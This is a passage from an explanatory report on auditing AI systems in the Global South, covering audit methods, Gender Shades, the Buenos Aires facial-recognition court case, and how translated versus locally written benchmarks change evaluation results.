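# Local datasets and data infrastructure for auditing AI systems outside the West

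## How algorithmic audits use data, and where they are done

An algorithmic audit is a structured, independent examination of a particular AI system's data, behaviour or effects, with documented findings. Auditors have studied how often face-analysis software mistakes women for men, how readily YouTube recommends conspiracy videos, and whether the programs governments use to ration help miss people who need it. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to government economists who wanted to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists later adopted their method for field experiments.

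To find out whether a system fails one group of people more often than another, an auditor needs data on cases from both groups and the right answer for each case. Such data can often be downloaded for the United States. Across much of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, which most writers on the subject call the Global South, it may not exist, or the agency that runs the system may hold it. This is the basis for the claim that local datasets, which come from the population, languages and conditions in which people use a system, are a precondition for holding AI to account there.

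### From a suspected harm to a published finding

Auditors have no standard procedure, but there is a common sequence. In December 2025, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *From harmful content to self-preferencing*, found no universal practical guidance on the steps of a platform audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), who collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in *AI auditing*, describe four stages: discovering a harm, setting a standard, analysing performance and communicating the result.

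The auditor begins with a specific system and a harm it may cause. The lead can come from complaints or the auditor's own research. The auditor then needs a standard for judging the system, which may be as loose as a principle of fairness or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US hiring, under which a group's selection rate should not fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

How an auditor gets data depends on the system. On a public website, the auditor can generate it. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms, of which 87 scraped results without posing as any particular user, 48 scraped them while imitating users with set traits, and 32 gathered material through crowdsourcing. To audit a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, the auditor can submit a batch of examples and compare the answers. For a system that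 a welfare office runs without public access, the most useful data may be outcome data, the office's own records of what happened to the people it scored.

The arithmetic at the centre is often simple. For a fraud detector, two error rates matter:

- false positive rate = honest claimants flagged ÷ all honest claimants
- false negative rate = fraudulent claimants passed ÷ all fraudulent claimants

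Suppose the detector flags 10 percent of honest claimants born in the country and 30 percent of honest migrants. These are its false positive rates, and they mean an honest migrant is three times as likely to face a wrongful investigation. If migrants make up 5 percent of honest claimants, the overall rate is 11 percent, which hides the gap. Calculating these rates requires knowing which claimants were honest. This information is the reference label, often called ground truth. Without it, the auditor can show that the detector flags migrants more often, but not that it flags them wrongly.

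Finally the auditor reports to the operator, a regulator or the public.

### Models, test sets and the systems around them

Developers fit a model to a training set. Developers and auditors then measure its performance on a test set, a separate collection of examples with known answers, because a model can do well on its training examples merely by reproducing them. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare systems. A model will probably do badly on a population missing from its training set, and auditors won't detect this if the population is also missing from the test set.

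A deployed system includes the institution, rules and staff that apply the model to real people, and a good score on a test set doesn't show how they use it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a case from Buenos Aires, where the city used facial recognition to find fugitives. In 2022, after two civil-society organisations brought a constitutional challenge, court-ordered technical examinations showed that operators had used the system to look up over 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. No test set of Argentine faces would have exposed this misuse, because the model could have matched every one of those people correctly.

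### Who audits, and with what access

In a first-party audit, the organisation that develops or runs a system examines it itself. In a second-party audit, a contractor hired by the organisation or its funder does the work. In a third-party audit, the work is done by outsiders who have no contract with the audited party, such as researchers, journalists, regulators, campaign groups or affected communities. These labels are not always used consistently. A development bank commissioned Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own organisation to audit a Brazilian hospital system, and they call the audit second-party in their text but third-party in a table.

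First-party auditors lack independence, and contractors have clients to please. Third-party auditors avoid both problems but usually get only black-box access, meaning that they can query the system and observe its outputs but can't inspect its inner workings, as white-box access would allow. Hartmann and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough and want a legal right to more. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the black box "largely a myth" because, in their experience, auditors need evidence of outcomes far more than they need a model's internal parameters. This dispute matters less here because both kinds of access still leave auditors needing data that someone else may hold. First-party auditors can use the organisation's records, and contractors can use what their contract allows, but third-party auditors have to supply their own test cases. The most independent auditors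 therefore depend most on public datasets or on datasets they make themselves.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of the second sort is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, wanted to know whether commercial gender classifiers, which guess a person's sex from a photograph, worked equally well on dark and light skin. They explain that they could not test this with existing datasets. By one estimate, the faces in the field's standard test set were 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent White. A recognition system's score of 97.35 percent on that set had been reported with no breakdown by race or gender.

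Buolamwini and Gebru also added skin-type labels to two other datasets, IJB-A and Adience. IJB-A is a US government collection of 500 public figures whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Only 22 of them, or 4.4 percent, were darker-skinned women. With 22 faces and a true error rate of one third, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 14 and 53 percent by chance. Adience had roughly 160 darker-skinned women, enough for a rough estimate, but its pictures varied freely in pose and conditions, so it would have been hard to tell whether errors came from the photographs or the classifier.

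For the paper "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards the darker or lighter end of the range of skin colour. The official portraits were also public, free to reuse and fairly uniform. Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, none of which disclosed its training data.

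| Error rate (percent) | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The right-hand column is what a vendor might have advertised. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of a classifier's verdicts that are wrong. Its totals fit a plainer reading, the share of each group's faces that got the wrong label: 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women, who were 21.3 percent of the set, accounts for 61 percent of IBM's errors, as the paper reports.)

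The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which could have explained the difference in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the South African parliament alone, whose pictures were good and whose members had the widest range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8 percent for Microsoft, 36.0 percent for Face++ and 33.1 percent for IBM. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on anyone else in that parliament. These results mostly rule out photo quality as the explanation, though the two researchers acknowledge that skin colour may be a proxy for face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

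Gender Shades is a slightly awkward precedent for audits outside the West. Portraits from three African parliaments made the finding possible, but the products came from American and Chinese firms, the auditors worked in the United States, and they examined no system in use in Rwanda or Senegal. New auditors also cannot simply continue the work, because the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, announced in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it would no longer distribute the portraits, many of which European data protection law now covers. A test set remains available only while someone hosts it and takes responsibility for it. Data infrastructure means datasets together with the hosting, documentation, access rules, staff and decision-making body that keep them usable.

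### Where auditors have looked

Urman and colleagues provide the most complete review of where academic audits are done. They searched the Scopus research database, screened 3,590 papers published through 2024, and kept the 176 that tested a platform open to the public. The review deliberately excluded police and welfare systems. Anyone can query Google or YouTube from anywhere, so unequal access to the systems cannot explain any geographic imbalance in the audits.

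The audits were still unevenly distributed. The United States featured in 100 of them, followed by Germany in 24. English was the language of 132 audits, German of 15 and Mandarin of 5. None focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. In 96 audits, at least one author worked at a US institution. A quarter of the studies covered a mixture of countries that the reviewers could not identify. The reviewers searched mainly in English. They also searched in five other European languages and Mandarin and found no further empirical audits, but they did not search in Portuguese, Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili. The review probably missed some work, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to reverse the ranking.

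Galdon Clavell and Magaard, among others, attribute two other figures to the review, 84 percent Western samples and 65 percent Western authors. Urman and colleagues were quoting both from *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023). *WEIRD FAccTs* studied a different set of papers, those from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI. Of 128 papers with human data from identifiable countries, 108, or 84 percent, used only Western participants. The 65 percent is the share of Western countries among the 20 where the authors worked, not the share of Western authors.

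Septiandri and colleagues found that 90 of the 128 papers relied entirely on existing datasets. The most used were a dataset on US incomes (23 papers), one on US criminal defendants (21) and one on German borrowers (13). Researchers study the places for which data already exists. The paper's abstract suggests that those who collected their own data looked further afield, but the difference was not statistically significant.

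### Counting audits of deployed systems

Academic papers on search engines contain little about the software that decides who gets a benefit. The main source on that software is a count that Galdon Clavell and Magaard published in July 2026 for the Eticas Foundation. They found fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems in the Global South over ten years, and ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. They found no full audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They compare these figures with the 234 algorithms that an earlier inventory had documented in Latin America's public sector alone. The two numbers cannot be used to calculate the share of systems audited, because the audits come from a much wider area and even the inventory's compilers often could not tell whether a listed system was still running. By comparison,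 a British government study in 2024 identified 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom.

The count includes only audits in a strict sense, meaning structured, independent evaluations of a specific system, in use or close to it, that examine training data, model behaviour or impacts and document the findings. It excludes journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and ratings of a country's readiness for AI. A looser or narrower definition would change the count. For example, Husanjot Chahal and Samanvya Hooda wrote in an essay for ORF, an Indian think tank, that audits had not been applied to algorithmic systems in India. They had public-sector accountability in mind, and academics had already published audits of commercial face tools on Indian faces.

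Eticas carries out audits on commission, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Their paper urges funders to require independent evaluation, which would bring work to organisations like theirs. A low count suits that argument, and the count rests on what their own team could find, though none of this makes it wrong. The count also depends on what is treated as one audit. A university laboratory in Chile has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models. If each were counted separately, these and the other published cases in the paper would already exceed twenty. However, the paper describes only eight cases as audits, and the commissioning bodies never released two of those, on child welfare and on job matching.

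Galdon Clavell and Magaard's count also misses some audits. An earlier version of the Urman review, *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), includes audits of YouTube recommendations in Indonesia, advertising profiles in Pakistan and the United States, and advertising in Brazil. All three examined systems in use, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard mention none of them. They may have meant to leave out platforms, but then it is hard to explain why they count commercial face tools for India. The later version of the review adds an audit with material in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, and records Kenya and Ethiopia once each among the countries studied. So there are audits from Southeast Asia, and probably from Sub-Saharan Africa too. More may appear in reports by campaign groups or in languages that neither team searched.

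The three named audits all used data that was scraped from an open platform or crowdsourced, and needed nothing from a ministry. Data on a child-protection score or a welfare register can't be collected in these ways, and the published record on such systems south of the Sahara may well be as bare as Galdon Clavell and Magaard report.

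## Whether accountability requires local data

Auditors have published very little on welfare and child-protection software outside the West, partly because data is scarce. It may still be possible to hold the agencies behind this software to account, but that depends on what accountability means, and people use the word loosely.

### What accountability is

Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration professor Mark Bovens complained that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

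The actor is a person or an organisation, so people can hold to account the ministry, police force or company responsible for an algorithm, but not the algorithm itself. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. An agency that publishes its documents online is being transparent, which Bovens regards as a prerequisite for accountability rather than a form of it. Consulting the public before a launch isn't accountability either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done.

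Scholars disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens included them because an actor that risks nothing is just passing on information. The consequences only have to be possible, they can be as informal as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure but usually must rely on parliament to force a change.

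Third-party auditors, like ombudsmen, can rarely compel anyone to act, but they can give a court or a newspaper facts that the audited organization has not volunteered.

### The argument for local data

The claim that accountability requires local data rests on a short argument:

1. A forum can judge an AI system only on evidence of what it does to the people affected.
2. Results measured on other populations do not supply that evidence.
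3. So the forum needs local data.

Local data is necessary for accountability if no forum can hold an operator to account without it, sufficient if accountability always follows once the data exists, and helpful if it makes accountability easier or more likely. It is not sufficient, since auditors have sometimes had good data and nothing came of it. The argument is about whether it is necessary. A single case of accountability without local data would show that it is not, though it could still be very helpful.

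"Local data" is also ambiguous. It can mean a local test set, or any record from the place, including a police force's log of its own searches. In the broader sense, it is hard to deny that accountability requires local data, because no court can judge the Buenos Aires police without some information from Buenos Aires. But that gives nobody a reason to build a dataset, so the claim worth testing is that accountability requires local test sets.

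The opening premise is too strong under Bovens's definition of accountability, which allows that an actor may have to account for its procedures as well as its outcomes. A court can ask whether a ministry had legal authority for a system or set up the supervision the law requires, and can rule against the ministry without learning anything about the people the system scored. But a ministry that follows every procedure may still run a system that fails the poor, so the argument still applies where a forum is judging effects.

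### Why results from other countries fall short

The usual fairness test compares a system's error rates across groups. Auditors have to choose the groups, find a way to tell who belongs to which, assume that each record describes one person, and decide how large a gap is unfair. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) asked whether the usual choices, which researchers had mostly worked out for the United States, suited India. The five researchers, all at Google, interviewed 36 people, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and policy. The interviewees had all spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and 24 were based in India. The researchers also studied news reports, policy documents and earlier research on AI systems in use in India.

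The interviewees described problems with each of these choices. Caste and religion are major grounds for discrimination in India, but the public cannot get data on employment, education or imprisonment by caste or religion. Indirect signs of group membership are also less reliable in India. American postcodes tend to have fairly uniform populations because of past segregation, while many Indian ones contain both slums and expensive houses. Skin tone corresponds only weakly to Indian social groups, and many interviewees said that the Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used in Gender Shades, was not calibrated for the range of Indian skin tones.

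A record may not describe the person named in it. Women often borrow phones, and the head of a household, typically a man, may answer surveys in the names of the household's women. The standard of fairness can also differ from place to place. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations, the quotas that India's constitution provides for Dalits (the people lowest in the caste hierarchy), Adivasis (indigenous peoples) and other groups. Equal error rates across castes would not show that a university's admissions software had filled these quotas.

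Sambasivan and colleagues provide good evidence that nobody can simply rerun an American fairness test in India. Their evidence about how badly any particular system performs there is weaker, because they gathered expert opinion and did not measure error rates. They also chose experts who work with marginalised groups, and such experts are more likely to hear about failures than about systems that work.

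Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three Indian audits that adapted the Gender Shades method, two of face-analysis services and one of speech recognition. In all three, systems that performed well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces or voices. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives an example from Tanzania, where more than 95 percent of roads are partly paved dirt roads. The government wanted software to help it set priorities for road maintenance, but the existing algorithms had been trained on smooth American and European roads and fell short. Testing them on American roads would not have revealed the problem. The government worked with researchers to label a Tanzanian dataset and train a new algorithm.

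Results can change from place to place even if a system recognises everyone equally well. Suppose a camera system flags 90 percent of the wanted people who walk past and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among 100,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are wanted, it flags 90 wanted people and about 100 others, so about 53 percent of its flags are wrong. If only 10 are wanted, it flags nine of them and about 100 others, so about 92 percent of its flags are wrong. An auditor could adjust a foreign result for this difference using a local count of wanted people, without a local test set. But this works only if the system misses wanted people and wrongly flags others at the same rates in both places, and the Indian audits give reason to doubt that.

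The second premise therefore holds up well for error rates, but Sambasivan and colleagues do not conclude that India's main need is better test sets. Their interviewees said that developers treated Indians as subjects for experiments and gave them little recourse, and that journalists and officials seldom questioned AI. In Bovens's terms, the forum was weak or missing.

Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting fairness measures to India can be "window dressing" while the people who build systems remain so distant from the people affected. One face-recognition service, used by police stations in eight Indian states, had a Western model retrained on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce its bias, but film stars there are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. The researchers also list five conditions behind the American bans and moratoria on face recognition. One is public data and access to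 systems. The others are long-established measures of group membership, companies that respond to complaints, officials engaged in technology policy, and an active press.

### Searches outside the fugitive list in Buenos Aires

In 2019, Buenos Aires introduced a face-recognition system that took identity numbers from the national register of arrest warrants (CONARC), fetched the matching photographs from the national identity registry, and searched for those faces in the city's camera feeds. By law, the police could search only for people on the warrant register or named in a court order. ODIA, an Argentine digital-rights group, challenged the system in court in 2020, and the human-rights organisation CELS later joined the case.

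The challengers could not test the algorithm. The city told the court that it had bought only a licence, had no access to the source code, and could not get it from the developer. The judge, Andrés Gallardo, could not find out who had supplied the algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*.

Gallardo could, however, demand records. CELS reports in *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) that, after an inspection of the police monitoring centre, he obtained the list of wanted people and then asked the identity registry whose biometric data it had passed to the city. The registry's answer showed that the city police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people. An expert report followed in July 2022. Biometric Update describes a report by the city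 and airport police that found records for 15,459 people who were not on the wanted list. Hundreds of other records had disappeared. The people whose data had been searched included politicians, journalists and human rights activists.

The examiners checked which people in the system's records were not on the wanted list. A complete check would also exclude anyone named in a court order. The check they ran needed no photographs, skin-type labels or error rates. The city's security minister disputed part of the evidence, saying that the queries to the identity registry had nothing to do with face recognition, as La Nación reported in *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento*. If he is right, the figure of 7.5 million does not describe this system, but his objection does not apply to the figure of 15,459.

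The city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case that July. His successor, Elena Liberatori, ruled in September 2022 that the city had put the system into use unconstitutionally, and the appeals court upheld her decision on 28 April 2023 (*Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino*, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, 2023). Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the system "was declared unconstitutional", which is slightly too simple, because the appeals court called it premature to strike down the law that created the system. The judges noted that a separate criminal complaint already covered the alleged misuse. They kept the system switched off mainly because the supervision that the law required was not fully working. This was accountability in Bovens's full sense, since the city had to explain itself, the judges found against it, and it could not use its system. The fault they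 found was procedural, and a test set would not have helped to establish it.

The same ruling provides the best evidence for the other side. CELS had argued, citing numerous specialist studies, that face recognition makes more mistakes on women and people with dark skin. The appeals court said the claim lacked adequate support. Some technical information had never come out in the case, so the judges did not know whether this system worked equally well on everyone. They ordered that the system stay off until the supervisory bodies had tested the software for unequal impact. General research on face recognition was thus enough to persuade the judges to order a test, but not to find discrimination.

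CELS cited an official city note that recorded 1,648 people brought to justice and 141 false positives, meaning people with no warrant against them whom the police had detained by mistake. These mistakes made up about 8 percent of the 1,789 detentions. The city blamed clerical errors in the warrant register and in letters from courts, and said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019. The city's figures and explanation do not show whether the mistakes fell more heavily on women or on darker-skinned people, or how many wanted people the cameras missed.

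In October 2026 the question of unequal impact was still open. Abel (2026) reported in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*, an article on the Argentine site AgendAR, that a court had lifted the suspension of the facial recognition system on condition that it could be audited, and that the type of audit was still under discussion. Auditors lack a test set, and a year earlier the contractor had said that it could provide no data because it only held a licence for another company's product. The city now wants a different supplier, so test results for the old software may soon be of little use. An auditor with a suitable set of Argentine faces could also test the replacement, if given access to it.

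### A published method in Salta

The Argentine province of Salta used a system to predict teenage pregnancies. Academics at the University of Buenos Aires had no test set of their own, but they reconstructed the system's method from its published description. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the academics found contamination in the training data and bias in the database.

Contamination is a leak of test examples into a model's training data, which inflates the model's scores. It can happen when a developer duplicates some records to balance a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Copies of one girl's record can then end up in both sets, and the model can get her case right by recognising it. A reader can spot this mistake from the order of the steps, without seeing the records.

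Suppose that 30 percent of the test records have a copy in the training set, and that the model gets all of these right and 60 percent of the others. The developer would report an accuracy of 72 percent (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60), although the model is right about only 60 percent of the girls it has not seen before. A critic who has only the published method can tell that 72 is too high but can't calculate the 60 or tell whether it is lower for poor or indigenous girls. Similarly, a description of whom officials surveyed may reveal bias in a database, but measuring the resulting errors requires data on the people they left out.

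Salta is a weaker counterexample than Buenos Aires. The academics showed that outsiders can find serious flaws without a test set, but accountability requires more than finding them, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard mention no forum that made the province answer for the flaws.

Both cases also depended on favourable circumstances, namely a published method and a judge who could demand records. Many auditors have neither. The Indian state of Telangana, for example, refused auditors access to a welfare system. A local test set would help such auditors only if they could submit its examples to the system, as anyone can with a commercial face-analysis service. Outsiders can't do this with a police or welfare system unless the operator cooperates.

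### Which questions need a local test set

Buenos Aires disproves the claim that accountability always requires a local test set. A narrower claim survives, which is that a forum needs local cases with known answers when it has to decide whom a system fails, and how often. The evidence required depends on the question:

| Question before the forum | Evidence that can answer it | Is a local test set necessary? |
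|---|---|---|
| Did the operator have legal authority and set up the required supervision? | Laws, contracts and administrative records | No |
| Did staff search for people they had no right to search for? | Search logs and the list of permitted names | No |
| Did the developer make a basic mistake in training or testing? | A full description of the method | No |
| What share of the people detained were the wrong people? | The operator's records of detentions | No |
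| Does the system fail more often on one group than on another? | Local cases with known answers and group labels | Usually |

The exception in the last row is an operator that records each person's group and later learns the correct answer in every case. Such records are hard to obtain because, for example, the files contain no record of a fugitive whom the cameras missed. Before launch the records do not exist, so a local test set is the only way to compare error rates between groups without trying the system on the public.

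## What makes a test dataset local

An auditor comparing a system's failures across groups usually needs local test cases with known answers, but a case can be local in several ways. It can be in the language and dialect that local people speak. It can be about something that applies to them, such as a pension they could claim. It can be designed to test for harms that happen there. It can also be written by people who live there.

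A test dataset is often local in some ways but not in others. AfriMMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in African languages, but human translators produced them from an American benchmark. *Where Are We?* (2025) lists its subjects as high-school geography, high-school microeconomics, elementary mathematics, international law and global facts. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which used the Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba versions, notes that all six share the same 100 source questions.

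The 3,471 questions in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) are about India and exist in 20 languages, but all of them began in English. A pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model produced them, and people then verified them. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first among the models tested. It may be the strongest of them, but it may also have had an advantage on questions it helped write. The team plans to have people in each region write a fifth of the questions in a future version.

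Test makers can easily overlook local categories of harm. In India, a safety test that covers insults about race and gender but not caste would pass a chatbot that insults Dalits, and translating the test into Hindi would not add the missing items.

Whether a test is local also depends on the system being tested and the people it affects. English questions about Nigerian health statistics may test a Lagos newsroom's chatbot better than Yoruba questions about American history.

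### Translating an existing test

The cheapest way to get a test in another language is to translate an existing one. The usual source is MMLU, an American benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A language model or translation service translates each question and its options, the letter of the correct answer stays the same, and a program checks that nothing is missing. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) puts the cost of translating 20 English benchmarks into Bengali at about $200. The paper's automated checks covered the file structure, missing fields and the answer key, so they would not catch a fluent Bengali sentence with the wrong meaning.

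Such errors may be common. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) used machine-translated science and mathematics questions in six Indian languages. A check of 300 translations, assisted by a language model, found a major error of meaning or an omission in 19 percent, though native speakers had not yet confirmed the figure. Errors at about that rate could badly distort a score. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of four-option questions right in English and reads Hindi just as well. If 19 percent of the Hindi questions are so garbled that it can only guess, its score falls to about 70 percent (0.81 × 80 + 0.19 × 25). An auditor would see a ten-point gap between English and Hindi caused entirely by the translation.

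Technical terms cause particular trouble because the right translation can depend on the field. In Tshivenda, a South African language, "register" is *ridzhisitara* in mathematics and *redzhistara* in an election (Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues, *Mafoko*, 2025). South African government departments and universities had compiled lists of such terms, but often left them in PDFs that translation software could not readily use. Marivate and colleagues gathered 25,189 entries into an open dataset. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the relevant entries, its score on 20 mathematics sentences nearly doubled, from a very low 7.3 to 13.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

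Even a perfect translation of a test dataset keeps the original's subject matter. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 28 percent of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9 percent of those focused on geography are about North America or Europe.

### Adapting a test

Adaptation adds editing by people who know the place, who correct the language and replace whatever does not fit. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for Kyrgyz, which about four million people in Kyrgyzstan speak. Two language models independently translated four English benchmarks, and the team compared the outputs to find disagreements. One native speaker then edited each item and another verified it. Finally, the team translated items back into English and spot-checked 10 percent of them. Nineteen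 students and four supervisors did the work as part of a university course, and a team without students would have to pay for that labour.

Even after editing, models did much worse on the Kyrgyz version of HellaSwag, one of the four benchmarks, than on the English original. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The wrong options are wrong partly because they sound odd, and translation can make them sound natural or make the right one sound odd. Turatali and colleagues suspect this explains the gap but do not claim to have proved it, and the models' weaker Kyrgyz could also be the cause. Models ranked in broadly the same order as in English on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word refers to.

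An editor can also adapt a question only partly. Changing dollars to soms is quick, but if the question depends on an American tax rule, the editor has to find an equivalent Kyrgyz rule or write a new question.

### Writing a test locally

Local authors start from local material or a local use, draft questions and answers, and have other people review them. National exams are convenient because a public body has already done most of this work. Turatali and colleagues, for example, obtained 7,977 questions from Kyrgyzstan's education ministry. However, *BhashaBench V1* (2025), which draws on Indian professional exams in subjects such as farming and law, acknowledges that they may favour formal education over practical experience. A model could therefore pass the farming questions and still misunderstand what a farmer asks.

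Without existing exams to draw on, people have to write the questions themselves. The same 19 Kyrgyz students wrote 400 reading-comprehension questions. A supervisor for each subject area checked them, and then a professional linguist reviewed the whole set. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test of health chatbots in India, made by a partnership of civil-society organisations, Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities. Paid native speakers of three languages helped to prepare the questions and judge the chatbots' answers. Projects like these cost more than translation mainly because each item takes several people's time.

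Some teams save time by having a language model draft the questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a review of Icelandic tests, warns that the resulting text can be as poor as machine translation.

Local authors may also have no say over which questions are kept. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI develops IndQA to improve AI reasoning across India's languages*, 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed the 2,278 questions in OpenAI's IndQA, which covers 12 Indian languages. But OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* explains that the company kept only questions that its own models had failed to answer well enough, and acknowledges that this may put its models at a disadvantage compared with competitors' models.

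Scores on locally written test items are hard to compare across languages, and careful review cannot fix this. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests whether models follow instructions in 14 Indian languages, has a translated half and a locally grounded half. Scores on the translated half are comparable across languages because the items are the same. On the local half, each language has different items, so a lower score in Tamil than in Hindi may only mean that the Tamil items were harder. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot serves Tamil speakers worse than Hindi speakers needs some shared items, and translation is the easiest way to get them. Local items are better for finding out whether the chatbot serves Tamil speakers well enough.

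### How much the choice changes the results

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) measured how well a translated test can stand in for a local one. They ran 29 language models on machine-translated MMLU questions in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, with about 2,800 per language. They then ran the same models on seven native question sets of 224 to 3,600 questions and compared the rankings.

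Across all 406 pairs of 29 models, the translated and native versions of questions from Swedish university-entrance and medical licensing exams agreed on which model was better about 95% of the time (a Kendall's tau of 0.89). On SwedishFacts, a set of 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events, the two versions agreed about 75% of the time (a tau of 0.51), compared with 50% expected by chance.

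Strong models tend to do well on every test, which could produce much of this agreement. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score still helped predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. It clearly did for four of the seven sets. The evidence was weaker for the Danish citizenship test and a small Estonian set, and there was no significant benefit for SwedishFacts, the only set without multiple-choice options. The format may account for part of the difference. All five languages are European, and machine translation handles many African and Asian languages less well.

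These results are about rankings, which help a buyer choose between models. An auditor usually examines one system and needs to know how often it fails. Two tests can rank 29 models identically and still give very different failure rates.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests separately for problems with a language and gaps in knowledge about a country. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The team then adapted the questions to the United Kingdom and the United States. A drop in accuracy when only the language changes shows a problem with the language, while a drop when only the country changes suggests that the model lacks the knowledge.

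These are the percentages of questions about Nigeria that each model got right:

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
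| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

In English, the eight models averaged 20 percent on questions about Nigeria and about 50 percent on questions about Britain and America. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by nine points, and letting models answer the Yorùbá questions in English recovered only about two of those points. N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, two small models adapted to African languages, did no better than the others. Most of the failures therefore came from missing knowledge.

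Switching the British and American questions from English to Yorùbá lowered the models' scores by 22 to 24 points. An auditor who had only these translated questions would have concluded that the models' main weakness was Yorùbá, and would have missed the 30-point gap in the models' knowledge of Nigeria.

The size of that gap is less certain than its existence. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 come from a single survey report, so they cover a narrow range of knowledge. Some British and American answers may also be easier to guess, since nearly every household in both countries has safe water. Afolabi and colleagues note that language was the larger problem in a different local test, Afri-MCQA, a set of 7,500 question-and-answer pairs that native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about everyday culture. Both tests are local, but models answer questions about African food and customs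 far better than questions about fertility rates.

### Why text for tests is scarce

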